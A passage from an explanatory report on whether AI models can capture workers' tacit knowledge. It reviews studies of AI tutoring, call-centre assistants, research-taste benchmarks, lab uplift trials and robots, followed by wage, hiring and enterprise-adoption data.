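Cho and colleagues also gave GPT-4o two general guides that American colleges and universities had already published online, one of them called "Positive Ways of Correcting Students". With these guides, its replies scored about as well overall as with the inferred steps. They were at least as caring but less useful, by 0.4 and 0.6 points for the two guides. The inferred steps stood out for combining a kind tone with good maths teaching. Since written advice could already produce the tone, the teaching is more likely to be something GPT-4o learned from the experts'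 replies.

### Did GPT-4o only copy the experts' style?

GPT-4o seems to have picked up the experts' reasoning and not only their turns of phrase. A handful of examples should have been enough to copy the phrasing, but when Cho and colleagues gave it only one to three excerpts, its replies were erratic and scored below or near the experts' level. With many more excerpts, the replies consistently scored above that level, and the scores then levelled off. Advice for writing tutors also worked less well than the inferred steps, even after the researchers replaced the writing terms with maths terms.

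These checks make simple copying unlikely, but they don't rule out that GPT-4o mainly learned a few easy habits, such as praising effort, because more examples would also make those habits easier to spot.

How well the method works also depends on the model. With Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from March 2024, the inferred steps worked no better than no guidance and worse than the experts' stated steps. The main results of the reply-writing test held with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025. A firm that could not get useful instructions from its records in early 2024 might therefore get good ones from the same records now.

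### The grading problem

GPT-4o inferred the steps and also graded the replies, so it may have given higher scores to replies that followed those steps. Cho and colleagues repeated the grading with xAI's model Grok and got similar results. This reduces the concern, but both models may be biased towards cheerful replies.

They also asked eight people with tutoring experience to rate 40 replies without knowing where each came from. The tutors' ratings correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.79 for caring but only 0.54 for usefulness, where 1 means identical rankings, so GPT-4o's ratings are more reliable for tone than for teaching. The 40 replies came from seven sources, or about six per source, which is too few for the tutors' ratings to show which set of steps was best.

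The larger problem is that no child saw any of the new replies. In one excerpt, a child says 6 times 9 plus 2 is 99. Praising the attempt and asking for 6 times 9 first would probably score well, but nobody knows whether it would help the child get the next problem right.

### Copying the best agents in a call centre

Customer service gives better evidence about results, because firms record what happens after each conversation. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 agents who provided technical support by chat. The agents' employer introduced an assistant, based on an early GPT model, that suggested replies they could use, edit or ignore. Its developer had trained it on past chats to favour responses like those of top performers.

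With the assistant, agents resolved about 15% more problems per hour on average. The gain was about 30% for the least experienced and least skilled agents, and close to zero for the most experienced and most skilled, whose quality fell slightly. New agents with the assistant did as well after two months as agents without it did after more than six. The best agents had supplied the examples, but their own output barely rose. This is one case of the dispute over who profits when skill is recorded.

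When software failures stopped the suggestions, agents who had worked with the assistant for a while still handled chats faster than they had before they got it, especially if they had followed its suggestions closely. They had apparently learned from the assistant and weren't just pasting its text. So some of the top performers' skill had reached other people without any top performer having to explain it. The firm introduced the assistant to agents at different times but not in random order, so the evidence is a little weaker than a randomized experiment's.

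Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, later ran a randomised test of a similar assistant. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports on 5,940 agents who handled returns, refunds and other complaints on Alibaba's shopping site Taobao. For four weeks in early 2024, about half had the assistant, which suggested a diagnosis and a solution for each problem. Alibaba had trained it on Taobao's own service chats and order details.

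Access to the assistant cut the time agents took to identify a problem by 7.9% and raised customers' ratings by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. These effects are small partly because agents used a suggestion in only about 29% of their chats on an average day. Ni and colleagues estimated that using the suggestions raised ratings by 0.18 points.

The assistant made the service faster and more pleasant, but it didn't solve more problems. Customers came back with the same problem within three days after 38% of chats, and the assistant made no difference to that rate. The inferred tutoring steps had also improved tone more clearly than usefulness.

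The top fifth of agents, by ratings before the test, did worse with the assistant. Their ratings fell and more of their customers came back. Agents usually had two or three chats open at once, and Ni and colleagues found that top agents who used the suggestions stayed away from each chat for longer and answered more slowly. The assistant may have disrupted a good routine without giving worse advice, so the decline doesn't necessarily show that these agents knew something it didn't. All the agents also had less than a year in the job, so the test provides little evidence about veterans.

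In both call centres, people made the final decisions. The results show that software can pass recorded skill from one worker to another, but they don't show how well the software would do without the worker.

### Choosing experiments

A model working without an expert did well in a test of scientific judgement. Researchers often call a colleague's knack for choosing experiments that turn out to be worth running "taste", and they find it hard to reduce to rules. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured two parts of taste, designing experiments and drawing conclusions from the results, on eight new problems in AI research, such as how to choose the best data for training a model.

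Jaffe and Sherburn separated judgement from programming skill. The person or model being tested described each experiment in words, and the same coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, always ran it and reported the results. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, and had at least two of them attempt each problem. The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. They counted only the best human attempt on each problem.

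The main measure is a ratio:

compute multiplier = chip time the expert needs to reach a score / chip time the model needs to reach the same score

Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3 times the best expert's speed, so it would need about 17 hours to get as far as the expert got in 40. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because results varied a lot between problems, but it stays above 1. An average attempt cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert.

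This lead is very recent. OpenAI's o1 had a multiplier of only 0.07, and the figure for the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Jaffe and Sherburn suggest the improvement may be a by-product of general progress, because AI companies may not be training directly for this skill. If so, a general model overtook the experts without anyone recording how they work. A company that spent 2025 collecting its researchers' decisions to build a specialised "taste" model might then have already lost its lead.

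The experts were still better at judging whether an improvement was real. The strongest of them began by measuring how much results varied when nothing had changed, and later ignored any gain smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a gain was real. But experts can easily explain this skill, so a firm could put it in the model's instructions.

Good judgement also involves predicting an experiment's results before it runs, and AI has progressed more slowly at this. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. They compared the predictions with a crude guess that each score would equal the last. The models had closed about half the gap between the accuracy of that guess and the best accuracy that random variation allows. On the current trend, they would close 90% of the gap by about October 2030.

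Among 540 of the models' solutions, none contained a component that was new to the scientific literature. Neither did any of the human experts' solutions, so a lack of invention doesn't explain any difference between them. Perhaps 40 hours of chip time is too little for a new idea to prove useful.

A more serious limitation is that the problems came with a clear score. On four of them, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and left the models to work out what counted as progress. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few problems, the fall could be due to chance, and the experts might also have done worse on this harder version, which they never tried. But experts often have to make judgements without a score, as the account manager does when the dairy never tells him or her how much more it would have paid for lids.

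The problems were also new to everyone by design, so the experts could not use the local knowledge they might have had in their own laboratories, such as which dataset was unreliable or which colleague's results needed checking. Opus 5.5 beat them on general judgement alone.

### Laboratory advice and laboratory hands

In biology, models also do better than specialists on written tests of practical problems, such as working out why an experiment failed. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results for the text-only part of one such test, the Virology Capabilities Test. Beam, a language model, answered 52% of the questions correctly, compared with 21.1% for human experts, and tied for third among 13 models.

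The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar lead with its own questions. Human experts scored 44%, and the best models scored almost 90% higher than that, or above 80%, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. By mid-2025, models had also overtaken experts on questions with photographs, such as one of a dish of bacteria.

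A good written answer doesn't necessarily help a novice do laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. The participants worked alone on laboratory tasks in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet but no AI, and the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

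Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because they needed to see how someone else's hands moved. People with AI found it less useful as the weeks passed, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit from AI. People with AI tended to get further through the intermediate steps, and Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range is 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no benefit and even some harm.

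The trial also does not isolate bodily skill. On one task the models often gave wrong technical details, which would have stopped even a participant with perfect manual skill. Newer models may make fewer such mistakes. AISI says that novices in its internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. It gives no figures for this, and heavier users may have succeeded more often because determined people both ask more questions and finish more tasks.

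Even so, models that could outscore specialists on written tests didn't measurably help beginners finish the work. Part of the specialists' advantage was either manual skill or knowing what to ask, and a few weeks of written advice gave the beginners too little of either.

### Robots

A robot can learn a movement from demonstrations and practice, much as an apprentice does, without having to explain it. In November 2026 Google DeepMind released a model that controls robots by turning camera images and instructions into movements. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, presents it as the company's most capable robot-control model yet.

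凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. A humanoid robot made by Apptronik picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed them. It succeeded 96% of the time. If that figure is per bracket, the robot failed with one in 25. Google DeepMind did not disclose the number of attempts, the length of the trial or the speed of the line, and there is no human score for comparison.

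Sorting brackets also doesn't take a person years to learn. Google DeepMind's laboratory tests included more delicate jobs, such as tying a bow on a gift box and transferring liquids with a pipette. According to 凤凰网科技, the new model succeeded 30% to 100% more often than the earlier baseline, depending on the type of task. Without the underlying rates, a 100% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 40% or from 50% to 100%.

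*谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (宋, 2026), another Chinese report, quotes Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, as saying that a few weeks of further training for this particular job brought large gains and that performance fell only slightly on the real production line. His company sells robots, so he has a commercial reason to present the results favourably. If he is right, a general robot model still gains a lot from specialised training, but a rival with the same model and access to a similar factory could catch up within weeks.

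Laboratory robots are further behind. *LabVLA* (2026) describes a robot model trained for scientific work and tested mostly in simulation. The real-world tests covered four benchtop tasks on one type of robot arm. The paper reports a "substantial" gap between these results and a system that scientists could trust with an actual experiment, because real laboratories add problems such as contamination, worn equipment and chemicals that vary from batch to batch. Experienced technicians learn to handle these problems as they arise, often without writing anything down.

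### Which kind of tacit knowledge has the least evidence?

Collins's division of tacit knowledge into relational, somatic and collective kinds helps explain why the results differ so much. AI does best with relational knowledge, which people could explain but haven't. The tutors' habit of praising effort is a clear example, and much of what the call-centre assistants passed on was probably similar. Where an employer has recorded enough staff conversations, a recent model can already recover much of this knowledge, so the knowledge is unlikely to give experienced staff there a lasting advantage.

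There is less evidence on somatic knowledge, the skill of the body, and it is mixed. Written advice did little for beginners in the laboratory, but robots are learning some movements directly. A technician's manual skill may therefore stay hard to replace for longer than her advice, though nobody has published a fair comparison between a robot and an experienced technician at the same bench.

Taste in choosing experiments is partly relational, as with the rule about measuring random variation first, and may partly be a feel for promising ideas that nobody has managed to describe. Opus 5.5 performed well without anyone having to separate the two.

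There is least evidence that AI can learn collective knowledge, which people pick up by living in a society. Language models clearly have some of it, since their replies to customers and children would otherwise sound ruder. But all of these tests used a standard fixed in advance. The researchers defined what counted as caring, TasteVal computed a score, and a bracket had to go into the right container. None of the tests checked whether a model can detect a change in what a group considers acceptable, which Collins thought would be hardest for machines.

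Uchihira (2026), in *Tacit Knowledge Management with Generative AI*, is more optimistic and argues that people can partly codify much of this collective knowledge. Uchihira proposes collecting fragments of it, such as voice messages and photographs that skilled workers record on the job, and having AI organise them for workshops where experienced and new staff discuss them. The system is still under development, and Uchihira leaves the full evaluation of its AI components to future work. The design also relies on people to interpret the fragments, so even a successful trial would not show that a model could interpret them alone.

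A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could collect real messages from packaging suppliers to their buyers, along with records of what the buyers did next, and ask both models and experienced account managers to predict which messages offended the buyers. They could repeat the test a year later, after something like a plastic shortage had made blunt demands for faster payment normal. If the models kept up by reading recent emails, collective knowledge would offer little more protection than relational knowledge. If they kept judging messages by last year's customs until someone in the trade corrected them, the account managers would have an advantage as long as customs kept changing.

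## What wages and hiring show about the value of experience

Tests of tutors, chat agents and researchers each cover only part of what an experienced employee does. Wages reflect more of it, because an employer pays for the whole job. If general models can replace experience, the extra pay for it should shrink.

Several economists instead expect AI to raise the value of experience, at least for now. They reason that AI makes codified knowledge easy to get and that schools mostly teach codified knowledge, so a year of schooling should add less to a person's pay. Experience should add more if tacit knowledge complements codified knowledge, meaning that each makes the other more useful. Suppose the packaging company gives all its staff a model that knows food-packaging law. A colleague with a degree in the subject loses an advantage. But when the account manager can tell over the phone that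 the purchasing director is ready to buy, she can now propose a new lid and confirm that it is legal during the same call, so her ability to read his mood brings in more orders.

The prediction about experience fails if AI supplies tacit knowledge too. That seems to have happened in the call-centre study, where the AI assistant helped new agents far more than veterans.

### Why schooling could pay less and experience more

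Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero (2026), in *Practice Makes Perfect*, set out the prediction as a production function, an equation for how much a worker produces:

Y = Q × [αZ^ρ + (1 − α)T^ρ]^(1/ρ), where Z = E + M

- Y is output, and Q covers everything else that affects it, such as demand.
- E is the codified knowledge that the worker learned at school, and M is the codified knowledge that AI supplies. Z is the sum of the two, so a fact from a model is as good as the same fact from a worker.
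- T is tacit knowledge, which grows with years of work.
- α sets the relative importance of codified knowledge.
- ρ equals (σ − 1)/σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily tacit and codified knowledge can replace each other. If σ is high, a firm short of experienced staff can compensate by giving everyone better reference material. If σ is below 1, reference material is of little use without someone who knows how to apply it, so tacit knowledge becomes more valuable as codified knowledge becomes plentiful.

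In the invented example below, α is 0.5 and a worker starts with one unit of each kind of knowledge. AI then supplies a second unit of codified knowledge. The table shows how much output rises if the worker has 1% more of either kind.

| Elasticity (σ) | 1% more tacit knowledge, before AI | After AI | 1% more schooling knowledge, before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50% | 0.67% | 0.50% | 0.17% |
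| 1 | 0.50% | 0.50% | 0.50% | 0.25% |
| 2 | 0.50% | 0.41% | 0.50% | 0.29% |

The value of schooling falls in every row, because AI substitutes directly for what the worker learned at school. Tacit knowledge gains value only in the top row. Levy Yeyati and colleagues assume, rather than estimate, that σ is below 1, so their prediction about schooling has a firmer basis than their prediction about experience.

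Long experience can lose value even when tacit knowledge as a whole gains. Some of what people learn at work concerns the tools of the time, such as how to get a correct quote out of a temperamental pricing system. If AI takes over the quoting, that skill is worth nothing. In the model, the return to one more year of experience therefore changes like this:

change in return = (rise in the value of tacit knowledge × know-how that the year adds) − loss on outdated routines

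People learn fastest at the start of their careers. Suppose AI raises the effect of 1% more tacit knowledge on wages by 0.05 percentage points. If a beginner's tacit knowledge grows by 12% a year, the wage return to that year of experience rises by 0.6 points. After 25 years, when tacit knowledge grows by only 2% a year, the return rises by 0.1 points. If outdated routines lower the return by 0.3 points at every stage, the net effect is a rise of 0.3 points for the beginner and a fall of 0.2 points for the veteran.

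### American pay since ChatGPT

Levy Yeyati and colleagues looked for this pattern in the Current Population Survey, a US government household survey. They started with 655,919 records of hourly pay from 2018 to June 2026. A 2021 index ranks occupations by how much the abilities they require overlap with what AI can do. They compared the top quarter, which includes lawyers, software developers and financial managers, with the bottom quarter, which includes truck drivers, waiters and construction labourers.

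They asked how much each additional year of schooling or experience adds to pay within an occupation. They estimated how that amount changed in the exposed occupations after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and subtracted the change in the bottom quarter. They counted experience as years since leaving school, so it includes any time out of work.

Before the release, a year of schooling added 7.5 log points to pay in exposed occupations (a log point is about 1%). Afterwards it added 0.55 log points less, a drop of about 7%. In the bottom quarter, a year of schooling added 1.7 log points both before and after.

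The return to experience rose for beginners and fell for veterans. On the fitted curve, the change switches from positive to negative at 18.1 years of experience.

| Years of experience | Change in what one more year adds to pay (log points) | Implied change in a graduate's wage (log points) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | +0.26 | −5.1 |
| 15 | No significant change | −3.2 |
| 25 | −0.12 | −3.5 |

The last column, rather than the slopes in the middle one, shows whether workers gained or lost pay. It compares the wage of someone with 16 years of schooling in an exposed occupation with what she would have earned if pay there had kept pace with the bottom quarter. Levy Yeyati and colleagues report the figure for 15 years of experience, and the other two are calculated from it and the slopes. All three workers lose, but the one with three years' experience loses most. The pay gap between her and the worker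 with 25 years' experience is wider than before ChatGPT, even though the latest of those 25 years added less to the more experienced worker's pay than they once would have. The levels are less certain than the slopes because they also depend on the assumption that average pay in the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel.

The result on schooling holds up in most of the researchers' checks. The slope was steady before ChatGPT's release and fell in the first year after it. When the researchers used January 2020 as a false date for the change, they found no effect. Leaving out computing jobs reduced the estimate only from 0.55 to 0.49.

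A bigger worry is how the Census Bureau records high pay. It replaces the top earnings with a standard figure, which affects 11.5% of records in exposed occupations and 0.7% in the bottom quarter, and it changed its method in April 2023. Using the new figures as recorded shrinks the fall in the return to schooling from 0.55 to 0.09. Levy Yeyati and colleagues reply that the new method gives every top earner in a month the same wage, which removes any difference that schooling makes among them. When they applied the old cap to the whole period, the fall was 0.53. Their reply is a good one, but they also cite a working paper by Absawy that found a rising education premium in the same survey, so the result may depend on how top earners are treated.

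The evidence on experience is weaker. The late-career slope may have started to change before ChatGPT, and more flexible curves put the decline nearer to 30 years than 18, so 18.1 years is not a reliable estimate of when experience stops raising wages. The early-career rise is much weaker when the researchers rank occupations by how much time a language model could save on their tasks. The rise might also reflect a change in who holds these jobs. If employers keep only the strongest people after the first few years, experience will seem to raise wages more even if employers pay the same for it as before.

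### Pay growth where experience is valuable

In *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest* (February 2026), Davis, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, calculated the experience premium for 205 occupations. This premium is the percentage by which experienced workers out-earn entry-level ones. The median was 40%, but the premium was below 10% for fast-food cooks and dry cleaners and above 100% for lawyers, credit analysts and insurance underwriters.

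Davis found no overall relationship between an occupation's exposure to AI and its wage growth since late 2022, but the relationship varied with the occupation's experience premium. The table shows how much wage growth differed for an occupation one standard deviation more exposed to AI.

| Experience premium | Difference in wage growth (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 0% | −0.28 |
| 40% (the median) | −0.05, not distinguishable from zero |
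| 90th percentile of occupations | +0.20 |

Davis assumed a straight-line relationship, under which the effect turns positive at a premium of about 49%. He interprets this as AI replacing beginners, who have only book learning, and helping experienced workers, who also have tacit knowledge. He concludes that returns to experience are rising in occupations exposed to AI.

Davis's data don't quite show that, because he measured how fast each occupation's average pay grew, not how the pay gap between its beginners and its experienced workers changed. Average pay can rise without anyone getting a raise if beginners leave and aren't replaced. Suppose an occupation has three beginners earning $50,000 and seven experienced workers earning $100,000, for an average of $85,000. If one beginner leaves, the average rises by 4.6%, to about $88,900. If the experienced workers earned only $55,000, the same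 departure would raise the average by just 0.7%. A freeze on hiring beginners could therefore make pay seem to grow faster in occupations where experienced workers earn much more than beginners, which is where Davis found faster growth.

### The missing young workers

Good evidence of such a freeze comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms. The August 2026 revision follows between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month, all at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026.

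The researchers found no widespread loss of jobs. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11% after November 2022, while in the other three fifths it grew by about 10%. Employment in the exposed jobs is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81), up from a 15% shortfall in July 2025. Employers hired fewer young workers into exposed jobs, but those already there did not leave or get dismissed any faster than in other jobs. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

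To see whether the type of knowledge matters, Brynjolfsson and colleagues scored each occupation on codified and tacit knowledge. The main text describes an index based on required education, work experience and training, but the appendix says a language model, GPT-5.4-mini, scored 7,514 job titles and descriptions from 1 to 10 on both kinds of knowledge. Its instructions listed mathematics and law as codified, and negotiation, coaching and customer service as tacit. The researchers averaged the scores for each occupation and split occupations into high and low groups.

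Young workers' employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely heavily on codified knowledge, and older workers' employment grew faster in those that rely heavily on tacit knowledge. Controlling for the share of college graduates in each occupation made the result for codified knowledge statistically insignificant, but the one for tacit knowledge among older workers remained significant. It is therefore hard to tell whether AI is replacing codified knowledge or something else is hurting the job market for graduates.

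The surviving result supports the theory less than it seems to. The scoring instructions also count building and mechanical knowledge as tacit, so the high group may include jobs that AI hardly affects. Experienced workers in those jobs could be doing better without AI making their knowledge more useful. Data on how people use Claude provide a more direct test. Employment of workers aged 41 to 49 grew about 2.4% more for each standard deviation increase in an occupation's tendency to work with Claude on tasks instead of handing them over. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 8% to 10% for each standard deviation increase in the tendency to hand tasks over.

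Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and don't claim that AI caused the shortfall. They list several reasons for caution:

- **Education.** Allowing for the share of graduates halves the gap between the most and least exposed fifths, from 18 percentage points to 9.
- **Earlier trends.** Exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic. Of the 30 points by which they have since fallen behind, about 13 only undo that boom.
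- **National data.** Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13.2 points in the ADP records but only 2.2 in a large government survey, where it could be due to chance. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, and disagree most on education, health and public administration.
- **Changes within firms.** Estimates that allow for each firm's overall hiring vary with the choice of firms, and some are no longer significant.

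*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary for general readers, says that no single study should settle the question. A Brookings review that covered the first version of the underlying paper went further, calling claims of harm to particular groups premature. It cited evidence that job postings in occupations exposed to AI began to fall in 2022, before ChatGPT, as interest rates rose. Interest rates have become a less convincing explanation because the shortfall kept growing long after they peaked.

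### Disagreements about pay and older workers

All three studies fit a world in which beginners have lost ground, but they disagree about how.

| Study | Pay | Older workers |
|---|---|---|
| Levy Yeyati and colleagues | Schooling adds less, and early experience adds more | Late-career years add less to pay |
| Davis | Exposure helps only where the experience premium is high | Little cause for concern where the premium is high |
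| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Base pay barely differs by age or exposure | Employment has kept pace |

The evidence on pay conflicts. The slopes in *Practice Makes Perfect* imply that a graduate with three years' experience in an exposed job earns about 5% less than she otherwise would. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no obvious relationship between exposure and the starting pay of young hires. But they measured only base pay, which excludes bonuses, overtime and commissions, and the firms they studied were larger than average. Employers that hire fewer beginners may also choose better ones, which would hide a fall in the pay of any given beginner.

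The two studies also rank occupations differently. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mainly rank them by time saved. When *Practice Makes Perfect* used that ranking, the early-career rise was much weaker, but the return to schooling still fell by 0.42 log points. The fall in the return to schooling is therefore better established than the rise in the return to experience, although only the rise bears directly on whether tacit knowledge protects people.

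The studies disagree about older workers mostly because they can detect different things. Davis compares experienced workers with beginners, so he can't tell whether the twenty-fifth year of experience adds less to pay than it used to. Payroll counts can't show this either, because a veteran may keep her job while the pay premium for her latest years shrinks. Levy Yeyati and colleagues can detect such a change, but their finding on it is the least secure of their results.

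One detail in the payroll data suggests that experience has become somewhat more valuable on the open market. Starting pay for older people who changed employers rose modestly faster in jobs exposed to AI, while base pay for those who stayed grew more slowly in those jobs. The account manager might therefore have to threaten to leave before her employer would match what she could earn elsewhere.

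### Who trains the next experts?

If employers hire fewer beginners now, they may have fewer experienced people to choose from later. In *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, Ide (2026) models a less obvious danger that can arise even if the number of entry-level jobs stays the same.

People in the model live for two periods, as novices and then as experts. A novice who works beside an expert acquires that expert's tacit skill. She can't borrow to pay for the training, because a lender can't take tacit knowledge as collateral. Her wage can't fall below zero either, so she has to work in exchange for it.

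Each expert oversees N units of routine tasks. Machines do I of them, and the expert hires N − I novices for the rest. In the long run, output grows from one generation to the next by a factor of

1 + g = (N − I)^θ

where θ is larger when the best experts are further ahead of the rest. In one of Ide's illustrations, N is 2.7, I is 1 and θ is 0.5, so output grows by about 30% per generation (1.7^0.5 = 1.30). If machines take over another 0.2 units of tasks, growth falls to about 22% (1.5^0.5 = 1.22).

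Output rises immediately because machines do the tasks better than novices, but each leading expert now trains fewer people. The other novices find work with less skilled experts, so they learn less and later pass on less. Automation slows the spread of the best tacit knowledge but does not stop it. Employment figures would not reveal the problem.

AI could have the opposite effect by letting experts take on more work. Suppose a senior banker runs one deal with four juniors. If AI cuts the number of juniors per deal to three but saves her enough time to run two deals, she trains six juniors instead of four. Ide thinks early evidence on generative AI fits the pessimistic case better, but he has little direct evidence on whether AI has changed whom young workers learn from. The basic model also assumes that novices learn only from experts, whereas the call-centre agents apparently learned something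 from their AI assistant.

Ide's model makes the evidence from wages harder to interpret. If fewer people gain good experience, those who already have it can charge more. The experience premium could therefore rise because trained people are scarce, even if AI had not made their knowledge more useful.

### When AI supplies the local knowledge

Levy Yeyati and colleagues assume that AI supplies codified knowledge and leaves the rest to people. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, assume nearly the reverse. In their model, AI gives advice about a person's own circumstances, and people's efforts to learn keep general knowledge up to date. Good decisions need both kinds of knowledge. Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) gives the example of an investor, who has to understand shares and bonds as well as her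 own plans and tolerance for risk.

People often gain local and general knowledge at the same time. An account manager who finds out why one dairy pays late also learns a little about how dairies pay in general, and some of that reaches others in the trade. She investigates for the sake of her own account. If an AI system already predicts when the dairy will pay, she has no reason to investigate, and others in the trade lose what they would have learned from her.

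In simplified notation, the stock of shared knowledge changes from one period to the next like this:

next G = 1 / (1/(G + L) + D)

G is the precision of shared knowledge, L is what people's learning adds to it, and D is how much the world has changed in the meantime. If G is 1, L is 0.25 and D is 0.2, G stays at 1. If AI advice halves L, G falls to about 0.92. Learning about one's own circumstances is then less useful, because there is less general knowledge to combine it with, so people learn even less in the next period.

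If AI advice is accurate enough and people cut back their learning enough because of it, shared knowledge eventually falls to zero and the personal advice becomes useless. People are therefore best off with moderately accurate AI. The Stone Center summary proposes a temporary moratorium on agentic AI until shared knowledge recovers, followed by a permanent cap on its accuracy.

*Practice Makes Perfect* and this model make different predictions about the account manager's pay. Her knowledge of the dairy becomes more valuable if AI supplies packaging law, but she loses that advantage if AI supplies knowledge of the dairy. Which happens may depend on whether her employer has connected a general model to its files. So far, the American wage data fit the first case better, but they come from a period when few firms had made that connection. Brookings noted that fewer than a fifth of US firms used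 AI at all.

The prediction of collapse is less convincing. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) objects that the model assumes AI cannot produce general knowledge, and that the result depends on how sharply people cut back on learning, which nobody has measured. Acemoglu and colleagues do relax the assumption about AI in an extension. When AI generates some general knowledge without human help, the stock of such knowledge can still shrink a great deal, but it no longer falls to zero.

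### A high price can be temporary

An employer that pays extra for experience evidently can't get the same work more cheaply today, but we can't tell from the premium how long that will last. Suppose the account manager earns $20,000 a year more than a beginner. Her employer would pay the same premium whether it was going to install a system trained on her calls next month or nobody could ever build one.

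Her pay might even rise shortly before it fell. While a model can draft contracts and check prices but can't judge the purchasing director, it lets her handle more clients, which makes each hour of her judgment more valuable. Once it can judge him too, it competes with her. The codifier's curse makes this more likely, because handling more clients also produces more recordings of her decisions.

The wage and payroll data end in June 2026, so they don't reflect the effect of the agents that found most of the hidden facts in Eon's invented company that September. They also combine three and a half years in which the models changed enormously. Better evidence of a lasting advantage would come from firms that have already given a capable model their records and upgraded the model several times. If those firms still paid the same premium for experience, the knowledge behind it would probably be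 hard to capture.

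## What companies that deployed AI found

If local knowledge keeps experienced workers ahead of general models, companies that deploy those models should run into trouble because the models lack it. But an AI project can also disappoint because the model costs too much, security rules block its access to files, the files are disorganized, or staff keep working as before. The cause matters to the account manager because a company won't need her to organize its files once they are in order.

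### The report behind the 95% figure

The best-known statistic on the subject, that 95% of companies' generative AI projects fail, comes from *The GenAI Divide*, which the NANDA initiative at the MIT Media Lab published in August 2025. The figure frightened stock-market investors, although Fortune (2025) pointed out that the research hadn't found exactly what they thought.

Rob Wiblin, of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, examined the figure in a 2026 video and found that the percentages covered every organisation in the study, including those that had never tried a project.

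| Stage reached with a custom AI tool | Share of organisations |
|---|---|
| Investigated one | 60% |
| Ran a pilot (a small trial) | 20% |
| Deployed one successfully | 5% |

By this count, a quarter of the organisations that ran a pilot succeeded. To count as a success, a project had to have a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit within six months, so one that broke even counted as a failure. The projects ran on models from 2024.

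The one-in-four figure isn't reliable either. Wiblin thinks the 5% comes from the study's 52 interviews, which would make it two or three companies. Even with a random sample, three successes in 52 would be compatible with a true rate between about 2% and 16%. The technology research firm Futuriom had already complained, in *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025), that the report didn't include the calculation behind its 95% figure.

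NANDA concluded that AI tools were struggling because they didn't learn, remember or adapt to their context, much as a believer in local knowledge would predict. However, Wiblin notes that in NANDA's own survey, the main obstacle to moving beyond a pilot was organisations' unwillingness to adopt new tools. All four authors were developing or selling AI agents, and they recommended their own project as a remedy without disclosing the conflict of interest. They may be right that poor memory limits AI tools, but their survey is weak evidence for it.

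The same study found that staff at more than 90% of the companies regularly used general AI tools for work. A tool that stores no information about the firm can still be useful if the user types in the local facts each time.

ISG, a consultancy that sells advice on AI projects, reported a more favourable figure in *State of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025). Of the AI uses it studied, 31% had reached full production, twice the share of a year earlier. This doesn't contradict NANDA's figure, because ISG counted projects and NANDA counted organisations.

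### What firms reported in 2026

The US Census Bureau sends its business survey to 200,000 firms at a time. The share that had used AI in the previous two weeks rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Among firms with at least 250 employees, the six-survey average had reached 40.7% by late October, as Willison (2026) showed in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*.

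Businesses are using AI more, but so far few have reported changes in staffing as a result. The Census Bureau has twice asked how AI affected a business's total employment over the previous six months. In the winter of 2023–24, 94.6% of the answers were "no change". Tabarrok (2026) reports in *AI and Employment* that two years later the share was 95.7%, with the remaining answers split almost evenly between more staff and fewer.

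Executives reported similar results in *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed nearly 6,000 of them in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 69% of their firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The Census Bureau counts many tiny businesses, which probably explains much of the difference between its usage figure and this one.

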